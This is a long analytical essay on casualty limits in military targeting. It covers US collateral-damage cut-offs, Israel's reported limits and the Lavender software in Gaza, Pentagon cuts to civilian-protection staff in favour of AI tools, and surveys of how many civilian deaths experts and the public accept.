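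The rule on timing has the same weakness. In the example, the cut-off is 30, so the day estimate of 19 and the night estimate of 11 are both "low". The analyst would report both figures, but the method would not require the commander to attack at night, when eight fewer people are likely to be hurt. The legal duty to take precautions might still require it.

But the American method is more careful than a weapon that fires whenever its estimate is below the limit. Under the 2009 edition, analysts normally reach level 5 only after exhausting all reasonable ways to reduce the harm. A commander must then decide, and can refuse a strike even if the estimate is "low". The objection applies more to a hurried headquarters that sees only the final label than to the written procedure.

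Requiring higher approval may also be a weak restraint. Rumsfeld approved all of the 50 or more strikes sent to him in 2003, which shows that a low cut-off protects civilians only if the person reviewing strikes above it is willing to reject them. His record doesn't prove that anybody was careless, since officers may have withheld proposals they expected him to reject.

### When the estimate is wrong

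A limit on expected casualties is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and the Joint Chiefs warned against presenting that estimate as a precise casualty count. The 2009 edition allowed analysts to use images up to 90 days old, or 180 days if there was no sign of change. In a besieged city, a family's living room can become a shelter for fifty people much sooner than that.

In March 2017 a US aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The strike killed at least 105 civilians, according to the US military's investigation. The investigators concluded that American and Iraqi forces hadn't known people were sheltering inside, and that the bomb had set off explosives placed there by the Islamic State. Some residents disputed the finding about the explosives. If the investigators were right, the estimate of expected civilian deaths accounted for neither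 the people inside nor the second blast.

The 2015 edition excludes secondary explosions because analysts cannot consistently predict them, so estimates can miss many deaths. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* recounts how, earlier that year, a Dutch airstrike on a car-bomb factory in Iraq ignited a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians.

Planners can also misidentify the target before anyone estimates occupancy. According to a note in the 2009 edition, most incidents of collateral damage resulted from this error. When a US drone killed an aid worker and nine members of his family in Kabul in August 2021, the military had mistaken him for an Islamic State bomber. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help much in such cases, because planners who mistake a civilian for a fighter leave him out of the estimate.

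For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. The coalition's rate came from its counts after the strikes, so the comparison can't show how far off its estimates before the strikes were. But a military can't use deaths it doesn't know about to correct its later estimates.

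A fair test would compare the estimate for every strike with what happened, including strikes where the estimate was too high. Defense Daily quotes an argument that such work could give commanders more freedom to act where the model exaggerates the danger, and let the military correct it where it underestimates the danger. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says that the process is already rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using weapons and strike analysis.

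### What applies now

In 2021 Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon had removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Doctrine is general guidance for the armed forces, so the rules of engagement for a particular campaign could still set a numerical limit. Those rules are normally classified, and no figure is public for the operations of 2025 and 2026.

The main public account of recent civilian casualties is the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). It counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen. The department says US forces routinely follow policies that protect civilians more than the law requires, but the report doesn't include a cut-off value for expected civilian deaths per strike.

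The deadliest of the three strikes, on the port of Ras Isa on 17 April, killed 80 civilians and injured 171. The report gives the death toll of the third, near Saada on 28 April, as both 68 and 47, because its table and text reverse the numbers of dead and injured. The overall total matches the table. Journalists and human rights groups reported that this strike hit a detention centre for African migrants, a type of site that belongs in the most sensitive category of the no-strike list.

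The report gives no estimates from before the strikes, so readers can't tell whether planners expected dozens of casualties at Ras Isa and somebody approved the attack anyway, or planners expected far fewer. A high estimate would raise questions about how much harm the government was willing to accept, and a low one about the estimation method.

The figures for 2025 may also rise, because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. The same report adds eight deaths from a ground operation in Iraq in January 2018, but a correction made eight years later is of little use to analysts planning the next strike. The total also leaves out deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

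### Fewer specialists and more software

The Pentagon had begun building an organisation for this kind of learning in 2022, with advisers in the regional commands and a central office to collect data on strikes. By October 2024 it had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts, according to the Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) made the programme standing policy, and the department still cites that instruction in its 2026 report.

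Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the civilian protection programme's staff, keeping one small office in Washington, and closing the programme. According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026), nine chose the first option and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, which the 2009 instruction had called the main cause of collateral damage. Hegseth left only a handful of people in place, though ProPublica reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon might partly revive the programme.

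In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which draws on his reporting, says the central office shrank from 40 people to nine. For Central Command, Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports a drop from 10 people to one, but ProPublica puts the full team at 16.

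Both articles based on Turse's reporting name Palantir's Maven Smart System as part of the replacement, and Truthout also names AskSage. Military personnel use both systems to assess the civilian environment around operations. A defense official called Maven a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic. That could be true if the software finds occupied buildings that a tired analyst would miss. Checking would require comparing the software's assessments with what investigators later find on the ground, and the Pentagon has cut many of the people who could do that.

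The evidence that AI-chosen targets led to civilian deaths is much weaker. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Truthout attributes the strike to an American Tomahawk missile and puts the toll at more than 150 people, over 100 of them children. It also repeats reports that personnel used AI to help select the school as a target and bypassed warnings about faulty targeting. Those reports are second-hand and should be treated as unconfirmed. According to The New Republic, the remaining staff of the civilian protection centre say they are not allowed to investigate the strike.

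## Israel's limits on civilian deaths in Gaza

Information about Israel's casualty limits in Gaza comes from journalists, who relied on military orders and on soldiers, most of whom spoke anonymously. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages.

+972 Magazine published detailed figures in *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One source said that in the early weeks of the war, the army let officers kill up to 20 civilians along with each junior militant. Another put the limit at 15. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a few battalion and brigade commanders. An officer called D. said the calculation used one number for a brigade commander and another for a battalion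 commander. This is very close to Zając's price tag, except that the number is set by a man's rank instead of a type of vehicle.

The *New York Times* published a broader investigation that December, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). It reported that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents, so the figure of 20 has much better support than the figure of 15, which rests on individual memories.

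| Date | Reported limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2023 | 20 civilians per strike | Military order, reported by Kingsley |
| 8 October | 500 civilians a day across all strikes, dropped two days later | Military order, reported by Kingsley |
| First weeks | 15 per junior militant, then 5, then more again | One anonymous officer, quoted by +972 Magazine |
| 5 November | Special permission needed above 10, for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Decision of the military leadership, reported by Kingsley |
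| October to December | More than 100 for a few senior commanders | Anonymous officers in both investigations |

Israeli protocols already had four levels of risk to civilians: no deaths, up to 5, up to 10 and up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude before a strike that nobody would be hurt, and they could only rarely risk 10 deaths or more. The October order made the highest level the standard. By late January 2024 the rules were tighter, but mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer.

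The anonymous accounts differ on how long the loosest rules lasted. One officer said the limit of 20 applied for most of his service, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two. The two officers may have served in different units.

One family experienced both the old rules and the new ones. In 2014 the army wanted to bomb the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a militia allied with Hamas. Officers telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the army bombed him without warning, killing him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour. The army confirmed only that it was targeting a member of Islamic Jihad, so it's unclear how many deaths the officers expected.

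These numbers were unusual by American standards. +972 Magazine quotes General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State, as saying in 2021 that the limit would have been 30 civilian deaths for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, calling some of the claims "baseless in fact" (The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). It said that its procedures require officers to assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target individually, that they do not make these assessments "categorically", and that it carries out no strike when the expected harm is excessive.

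By December the army had acknowledged to the *Times* that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October. It defended the changes by citing the scale of the attack, the tunnels under Gaza and the way militants hide among civilians. Its earlier statement that its legal policy had stayed the same concerned who counts as a lawful target. The two statements are consistent, because an army can keep the same definition of a target and still accept far more civilian deaths for each one.

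On paper, the order of 7 October is also compatible with individual assessment. If the limit of 20 only determined who could approve a strike, as the American cut-off does, an officer could still have refused to kill twelve people for the sake of one junior militant. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that nobody weighed strikes on junior militants in this way. One of them, A., said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Dorsey cites his testimony as an example of a fixed number replacing the case-by-case judgement the law requires.

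Records of rejected strikes would help settle the question. If officers often turned down strikes that were within the limit, the army's account would look much stronger. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. The Guardian's article, archived by the AI Incident Database, used the same officers' testimony, so it doesn't independently confirm what they said.

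Testimony from an officer called C. suggests that the numbers did not come from a careful valuation. He said the army attacked junior militants with unguided bombs because it didn't want to "waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". If he is right, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill men it considered too unimportant for a guided bomb. Guided bombs were scarce, and the army feared a second war in Lebanon. A shortage may excuse an attacker from using a better weapon, but it doesn't make the target more valuable. The IDF said that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

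### What Lavender was reported to do

The officers said many of the junior targets came from a system called Lavender. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it then searched surveillance data on the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics.

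Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the method was "positive unlabeled learning". The software receives examples of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown, and it identifies characteristics the known militants share. The organisation bases this partly on a February 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. A book by the unit's commander lists some possible signs, such as belonging to a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses, which people displaced by war also do.

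Officers chose the rating at which a person became a potential target. A senior officer called B told +972 Magazine that they lowered it on days when they ran out of targets, and that a broader definition of a militant included police officers and civil defence workers. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The sources said the army then let officers rely on the list. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The real number could have been higher, because accuracy measured at one rating may not hold for people with lower ratings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

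A casualty limit doesn't protect people whom planners mistake for fighters, as happened in the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Suppose Lavender wrongly marks a shopkeeper, and officers expect 15 of his relatives and neighbours to die with him. The strike is within a limit of 15 because they don't count the shopkeeper as a civilian. But all 16 people are civilians, and killing them brings no military advantage.

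Senior commanders set the casualty limits, and officers applied them to targets that software had produced. Other software estimated how many people were in a building, and a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a suspect had come home. None of the sources said that Lavender estimated civilian deaths, weighed them against military advantage or launched an attack. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepts that these tools are not autonomous weapons, because people decide on each attack and carry it out separately.

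The IDF disputes even the more limited description. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence from different sources. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended Lavender as a tool for collecting and analysing information. The IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the officer described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". However, Human Rights Watch is not certain that he was talking about Lavender rather than another tool built on the same technology.

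The *Times* interviews fit the army's description somewhat better. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Three officers said that in some units a man's presence in Lavender was enough to confirm him as a target. In other units, officers first had to hear him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The army replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The officers and the army may both be accurately describing what happened in different units.

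The purpose of the software is less disputed. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the army acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

### More targets under the same limit

Like Zając's limit per tank, a limit per strike doesn't cap the total. These are the most civilian deaths the rules would allow:

| Strikes | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
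|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

These figures are maximums, and many strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allows. But they show why the number of targets matters as much as the limit. If an army carries out 100 strikes with a limit of 20 civilian deaths each, and later 1,000 strikes with a limit of 10, the maximum rises from 2,000 deaths to 10,000 even though the rule for each strike is stricter.

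In earlier wars, the time needed to investigate people limited the number of strikes. Officers worked from a "target bank" of hundreds of people and places that analysts had already vetted. In October 2023 they used up much of it within days, and many then came under pressure to propose a certain number of new targets each day. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that digital tools let them produce as many targets in days as they used to produce in a year. The additional targets were mostly less valuable, because the army already knew the senior commanders and used the software to find low-ranking men. If a limit of 20 civilian deaths was too high for a junior fighter, the army could now make that mistake in thousands of strikes.

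At least briefly, the order of 8 October capped the number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger at 500 a day. If every strike endangered the full allowance of 20 civilians, the army could carry out 25 strikes a day. Finding more targets would not have raised the cap, so officers would have had to choose which targets mattered most.

Even so, 500 a day was a very loose cap, since it would have allowed 15,000 deaths in a month. The Gaza health ministry counted more than 15,000 deaths, including fighters, in the first two months of the war, or about 250 a day. The cap would probably have stopped strikes only on the worst days. Military officials described it to the *Times* as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The leadership removed the cap after two days, and officers could then approve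 as many strikes as they believed were legal.

### Counting people by their phones

Whether a strike was within the limit depended on how many people the army thought were in the building. In earlier campaigns, intelligence staff often watched a particular building to find out. In this war they often used a much quicker method, according to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to the *Times*.

The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with the level before the war and used the difference to estimate how many residents had left. Then it assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

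expected occupants = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents still there

+972 Magazine gives the example of a house with ten residents, which the software would count as having five if half the neighbourhood's population had left. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha, one of the few officers to discuss the phone-tracking system under his own name, admitted that it wasn't perfect but said it gave the army the information it needed to make a decision.

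The method undercounts people if their phones stop working. Suppose 60% of the residents are still in the sector, but half of them can't charge their phones. The software detects only 30% of the usual phone use, so it counts the house of ten as three people instead of six. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the only local power station had run out of fuel. Small children also don't carry phones.

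People also crowd together in wartime. If ten buildings each housed ten people and half of the residents left, the remaining 50 might gather in two of the buildings. The software would have the right total for the neighbourhood but would estimate five people in every building, when eight were empty and two held 25 each. A strike on one of the crowded buildings would look acceptable under a limit of 20, or even of 5.

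The choice of houses probably made this worse. Officers bombed many houses because a suspect had just come home, and a house the father returns to at night is more likely than its neighbours to have the rest of the family inside. The sector average would therefore tend to underestimate the number of people in those houses.

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The army told the *Times* it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the family had lived there before the war, but by then 52 people were sheltering on the bottom two floors. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. Most of the neighbourhood's residents had left. If the army's figures showed that 20% remained, an invented but plausible number, the formula would have estimated about three people in the house, and a limit of either 5 or 20 would have permitted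 the strike.

Estimates also went out of date. One source told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside.

The army had chances to discover these errors. Starting in November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the method, and analysts in the Israeli air force urged colleagues to check buildings with drones. But eleven officers told the *Times* that the army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. To save time, it stopped doing the usual checks after strikes on junior militants, according to +972 Magazine.

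Some of the population figures may have been a decade old. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data, apparently posted by mistake, in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data included population counts consistent with a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for.

Statistical estimates can be accurate in war. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis in Just Security, describes how Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed it was 245. The article suggests that estimates of occupancy might also become reliable if the Israeli army kept comparing them with what it found after strikes.

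According to the analysis, the method breaks the duty to take feasible precautions unless such checks are made. The army could reply that it had nothing better in the first days, and that a rough estimate is preferable to none. That may be right for some strikes, but it is less convincing as a defence of a routine practice, because Gaza is only about 25 miles long and Israel watched it with drones day and night.

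### The Shehadeh bombing and the 2006 judgment

Israel had investigated a similar failure before. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City to kill Salah Shehadeh, a leader of Hamas's armed wing. The bomb also killed 14 bystanders, by Just Security's count. A government-appointed commission later concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the army had put enough resources into examining the expected harm. The commission stressed that planners need positive intelligence about whether civilians are near the target, which an estimate based on the average for several city blocks hardly provides.

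In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court ruled on the policy of targeted killing. It neither banned such attacks nor approved them all, and it required information that had been "most thoroughly verified" before an attack. The judges illustrated proportionality with two easy cases. Soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch even if a neighbour is hurt, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. The limits of 15 and 20 fall between these cases, and the court set no number there. But the verification it required is hard to reconcile with a 20-second check on whether the target is a man.

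### Investigations and court cases

In December 2024 the army said that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. Kingsley reported that nobody had been charged by then. The army was known to have dismissed two officers for their part in the air campaign, after a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

The best-known international cases do not directly test the casualty limits. South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice alleges genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The charges it announced included starvation and attacks directed at civilians, but not disproportionate attacks.

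The army's estimates could make a charge of disproportionate attack harder to prove. The Rome Statute requires an attacker to have known that the harm would be clearly excessive, and an officer who bombed a house after the software counted three people could say that he expected three deaths. His defence would be weaker if he had heard the American warnings and still chose not to send a drone to check the count.

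## How much civilian harm experts, the public and language models accept

Political leaders and senior commanders set the American and Israeli limits, and they did not publish their reasons for choosing 30 civilian deaths, or 20. A designer might get better numbers for a decision table from specialists in the law and ethics of war, if those specialists broadly agreed on how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given target.

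Daniel Statman, an Israeli philosopher who helped draft his army's ethical code, ran an experiment with several colleagues to find out whether they do. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) reported the results in Hebrew in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. The *European Journal of International Law* published an English article on the experiment, *Unreliable Protection* (2020).

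### The headquarters and the air base

The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about an imaginary war in which country B has invaded country A to annex part of it. After two weeks of heavy losses, A has a chance to bomb B's military headquarters, which is beside a densely populated area. The attack would considerably damage B's ability to run the war, but the chance will probably be gone tomorrow. In another scenario, the target is a fairly small air base, also near homes, and B has two other air bases.

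The researchers told participants that A could not gain the same advantage with fewer deaths, so that they would judge only proportionality. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then had to say whether A could attack only if no civilians would die, only up to a number of civilian deaths that they filled in, or with almost no limit on civilian deaths. Participants could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers told them to ignore injuries and damage to buildings.

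These figures cover the people who filled in a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.

| Group | People who gave a number (headquarters / air base) | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 66 / 69 | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 99 / 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
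| American public | 196 / 160 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

About a quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. The averages are useless because a few people gave enormous numbers. The officers' average for the headquarters, for example, was 11,448.

The academics and officers understood the rule. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, no deaths and almost any number. On average, both groups accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, although the officers' median was the same for both targets. The public's answers were spread fairly evenly between the two extremes and a specific number, and about a quarter of the public didn't accept the headquarters as a legitimate target.

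For the air base, the three groups look similar in how much civilian harm they accept. The disagreement is among individuals within each group, so a designer couldn't avoid it by consulting only officers or only academics.

Nationality made more difference than profession. For the headquarters, the middle half of answers spanned 950 deaths among American officers and 83 among Israeli officers. It spanned 935 among American academics and 115 among academics from other countries. The Americans also gave higher numbers, which Statman and colleagues think partly explains their wider range, because people become less sensitive to differences as numbers grow. Even allowing for that, they found less agreement than they would expect.

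The researchers counted a group's answers as reasonably consistent if the range of the middle half of the answers was no larger than the median. No group met this standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. The researchers chose the cut-off themselves, and a slightly looser one would have let the non-American academics pass but made little difference to the Americans.

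Statman and colleagues conclude that civilians can't rely on the proportionality rule to protect them, even when both sides try to follow it. They also doubt that experts can judge reliably afterwards whether an attack was proportionate. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, says the missing piece is a coefficient that would convert a target's military value into a number of permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he says. Kwik and colleagues' formula needs such a number for its threshold, p.

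### Reasons for caution about the experiment

Only 66 of the 289 academics and 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for the headquarters. The others presumably rejected the target, chose one of the extremes or said they had no reasoned answer. The table covers only the people who gave a number, so it probably leaves out philosophers who believe that no number can be right. The participants as a whole disagreed more than the table shows.

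The participants may also have disagreed more about the military advantage of bombing the headquarters than about the value of lives. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who wrote a reply for the Hebrew report, lists different estimates of that advantage as one likely cause of the spread in answers. One officer may expect the bombing to paralyse the invasion, while another expects B's deputies to take over by evening. They could give very different numbers even if they weighed lives against advantage in exactly the same way. The researchers gave the advantage no score, and told participants that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the outcome of the war or the number of lives lost.

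Three military law specialists, Blank, Corn and Jensen, had made a similar complaint about a survey by the political scientist Janina Dill, saying that her scenarios lacked context. Dill replies in *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, published in Just Security, that a commander who knows the whole context still has to decide how much loss of life the advantage justifies. She adds that a survey with more detailed scenarios would partly measure how people interpret the detail. That is a fair defence of short scenarios, but people can still imagine the missing detail. A better test might state the advantage in fixed terms, such as a three-day delay to the enemy's offensive, and see whether the numbers come closer together.

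The participants answered alone, without a lawyer or planning staff. They also had to name a maximum, whereas a commander usually receives a casualty estimate and has to say yes or no. They weren't at war either, and Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan write that soldiers tend to become more permissive when they feel threatened. The Israeli officers in this experiment were stricter than the Americans, but they answered years before the Hamas attack of October 2023, so their answers are poor evidence of what officers would accept after it.

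Dorsey fears that a preset number will anchor commanders' judgments, and the experiment gives some evidence on this. Some participants read that the attack would kill 30 civilians before they gave their own limit. Statman and colleagues report that this influenced the academics and the public, although their statistical model estimates the effect imprecisely. They found no such effect among the officers, which is mildly reassuring, but reading a figure once in a questionnaire is very different from working under an official limit for months.

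Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who replied to the experiment, argues that the rule protects civilians mainly by making attackers gather intelligence, plan to reduce the harm, warn people where possible and investigate afterwards. He rejects the idea that it is meant to produce a number. He points out that international courts have never convicted anyone merely because the harm was excessive. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. Taking these precautions would be good advice for an army, but the designer of an autonomous weapon needs a rule for whether it should fire when it has taken every precaution and is still expected to kill eight people.

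Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the proportionality rule because experts agree about extreme cases. A table could record that agreement by permitting strikes that do very little harm for a large advantage, forbidding those that do great harm for a small one, and leaving all other cases to a person. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article about the experiment, doubts that experts can give practical guidance and suggests looking at the question through virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do and can't be written as an entry in a table.

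### The lawyer and the commander

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia expected some of this disagreement. It told the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm, and that commanders with different training, combat experience or national military histories would not always agree in close cases either.

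In the experiment, the academics accepted a median of 125 deaths for the headquarters and the officers accepted 50, although many readers would probably expect lawyers to be stricter than officers. The comparison is loose, because slightly under half the academics worked in law and the researchers did not ask specifically for human rights lawyers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that letting academics fill in a table would make it humane.

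The review's other prediction was more accurate. National background mattered a lot, as expected, but Statman and colleagues found no substantial difference between officers with and without combat experience. The national difference is a problem for an alliance that wants to share a table, since American and Israeli officers learn the same legal rule and apply it differently.

### The public and people who live under attack

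Surveys show that many members of the public accept the idea behind the rule. *Not Just a War Theory* finds that Americans are less willing to kill foreign civilians when destroying the target would bring less military advantage. Most would also risk some American soldiers' lives to prevent a larger number of civilian deaths. But the paper also finds that these commitments are heavily biased towards protecting American soldiers.

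The public in Statman's experiment did not reliably accept more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Both results can be right if people notice a large difference in military value but miss a moderate one. In that case, a designer might learn from a survey that the limit should be higher for more valuable targets, but not how much higher.

People who have lived through attacks may judge civilian harm differently. In 2015 Dill interviewed 87 Afghan civilians in Kabul whom the war had directly harmed (Dill 2019, *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data*). *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality* (2019), her article on the interviews with victims of attacks by the US-led coalition, found that moral principles also shaped their attitudes, which varied with whether they thought the attacker had harmed them unintentionally and out of necessity. Military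 doctrine and most earlier research had held that civilians simply turn against whichever side harms them.

These were long interviews with a small group, so they can't show what most Afghans thought, and no one could derive a casualty limit from them. They do suggest that victims care whether the deaths could have been avoided, which a count of expected deaths doesn't measure. Two strikes that each kill four people would get the same harm score, even if one was the only way to stop an attack and the other could have waited until the street was empty.

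### Soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives

Some philosophers try to narrow the range by argument. Thomas Hurka's ratio of roughly one soldier's life to one enemy civilian's is the most useful to a designer because it gives a number. He reasons that a country may give extra weight to its own people, but that soldiers have a weaker claim to protection than civilians. He thinks these considerations roughly cancel out.

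Suppose bombing B's headquarters would save 100 of A's soldiers. Under Hurka's ratio, A could accept about 100 civilian deaths, close to the academics' median. If the attack would save only 20 soldiers, the limit would be about 20, and most of the officers who gave a number would have accepted more than that.

Hurka's ratio needs a forecast that commanders can rarely make. Another weakness, shared with Kwik and colleagues' ratio test, is that it sets no upper limit on civilian harm, so it would allow an attack that killed 1,000 civilians to save 1,000 soldiers.

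Bohrer and Osiel write in *Proportionality in Military Force at War’s Multiple Levels* that international law has no clear answer on how far a state may protect its soldiers if this means significantly more civilian deaths, and that many states have put their soldiers first in recent wars. If the American public shares that preference, Hurka's ratio may protect foreign civilians better than a table based on opinion polls.

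To find a limit another way, Kremnitzer suggests that planners ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider acceptable if the enemy attacked them for a similar military advantage. This resembles the "as-if" thesis, which says that commanders should judge an attack as if the civilians at risk were their own citizens. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) traces the debate about the thesis to Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit, who proposed it in response to the Gaza war of 2008–2009.

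The test is good at exposing prejudice, because an officer who would accept 20 deaths in Gaza, but never in Tel Aviv, to kill one junior militant has to explain the difference. It is less useful for setting a number, because officers who disagree about how many foreigners may die for an air base will probably disagree about their compatriots too. Some will say that no deaths among their own people would be acceptable, which would rule out almost any air strike in a city.

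### Attacking only when the case is clear

Adil Haque's answer to disagreement is to forbid any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. A designer could apply this to the experiment by calling an attack "clearly" proportionate if three-quarters of the people who gave a number would accept the expected deaths. The limits would then be:

| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 50 | 15 |
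| Officers | 30 | 20 |
| American public | 10 | 12 |

For the air base, this brings the groups within eight deaths of each other. Haque's standard is therefore easier to put into a table than the ordinary rule, under which anything from 12 to 100 could look reasonable. But the designer still makes a value judgement by choosing three-quarters as the threshold. Requiring nine people in ten to agree would lower every limit, and so would counting the people who said no deaths were acceptable.

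Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that an army that avoids every doubtful attack may leave its own civilians exposed and help an enemy with immoral aims. They suggest that a state might follow the cautious policy only when its survival isn't at stake. In their scenario, A has been invaded and is losing people every day, so it might well claim this exception. Most governments at war would be tempted to do the same, so an army would need to define the exception before the war started.

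### Whether a child counts for more

Most legal experts assume that every civilian counts equally. Provost and Wijenayake, in *Collateral kids* (2024), argue that the law requires armies to give more weight to harm to children, because the law of war gives children special protection elsewhere and because children are vulnerable and blameless. They interviewed ten current and former members of five countries' militaries, including those of Israel, India and Canada, and found that nobody was indifferent to children among the likely victims. One Israeli military lawyer told them that in targeted killings there had been "a basic rule that you cannot kill children", though they note that practice changed after October 2023.

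In their opening example, a drone has found the leader of an armed group in an isolated house with seven other people. Six of them turn out to be children under ten at a birthday party, and the army must presume that the seventh is a civilian too. Here is what different weights would do to the count:

| Weight of one child | Total for the house |
|---|---|
| 1 adult | 7 |
| 2 adults | 13 |
| 5 adults | 31 |

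With a limit of 20, the strike would pass at a weight of 1 or 2 and fail at a weight of 5. Provost and Wijenayake quote Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli army, who complained that the rule gives no exchange rate. "Does one child equal one dead grownup, or does he equal five grownups?" he asked. He said he needed numbers to instruct soldiers.

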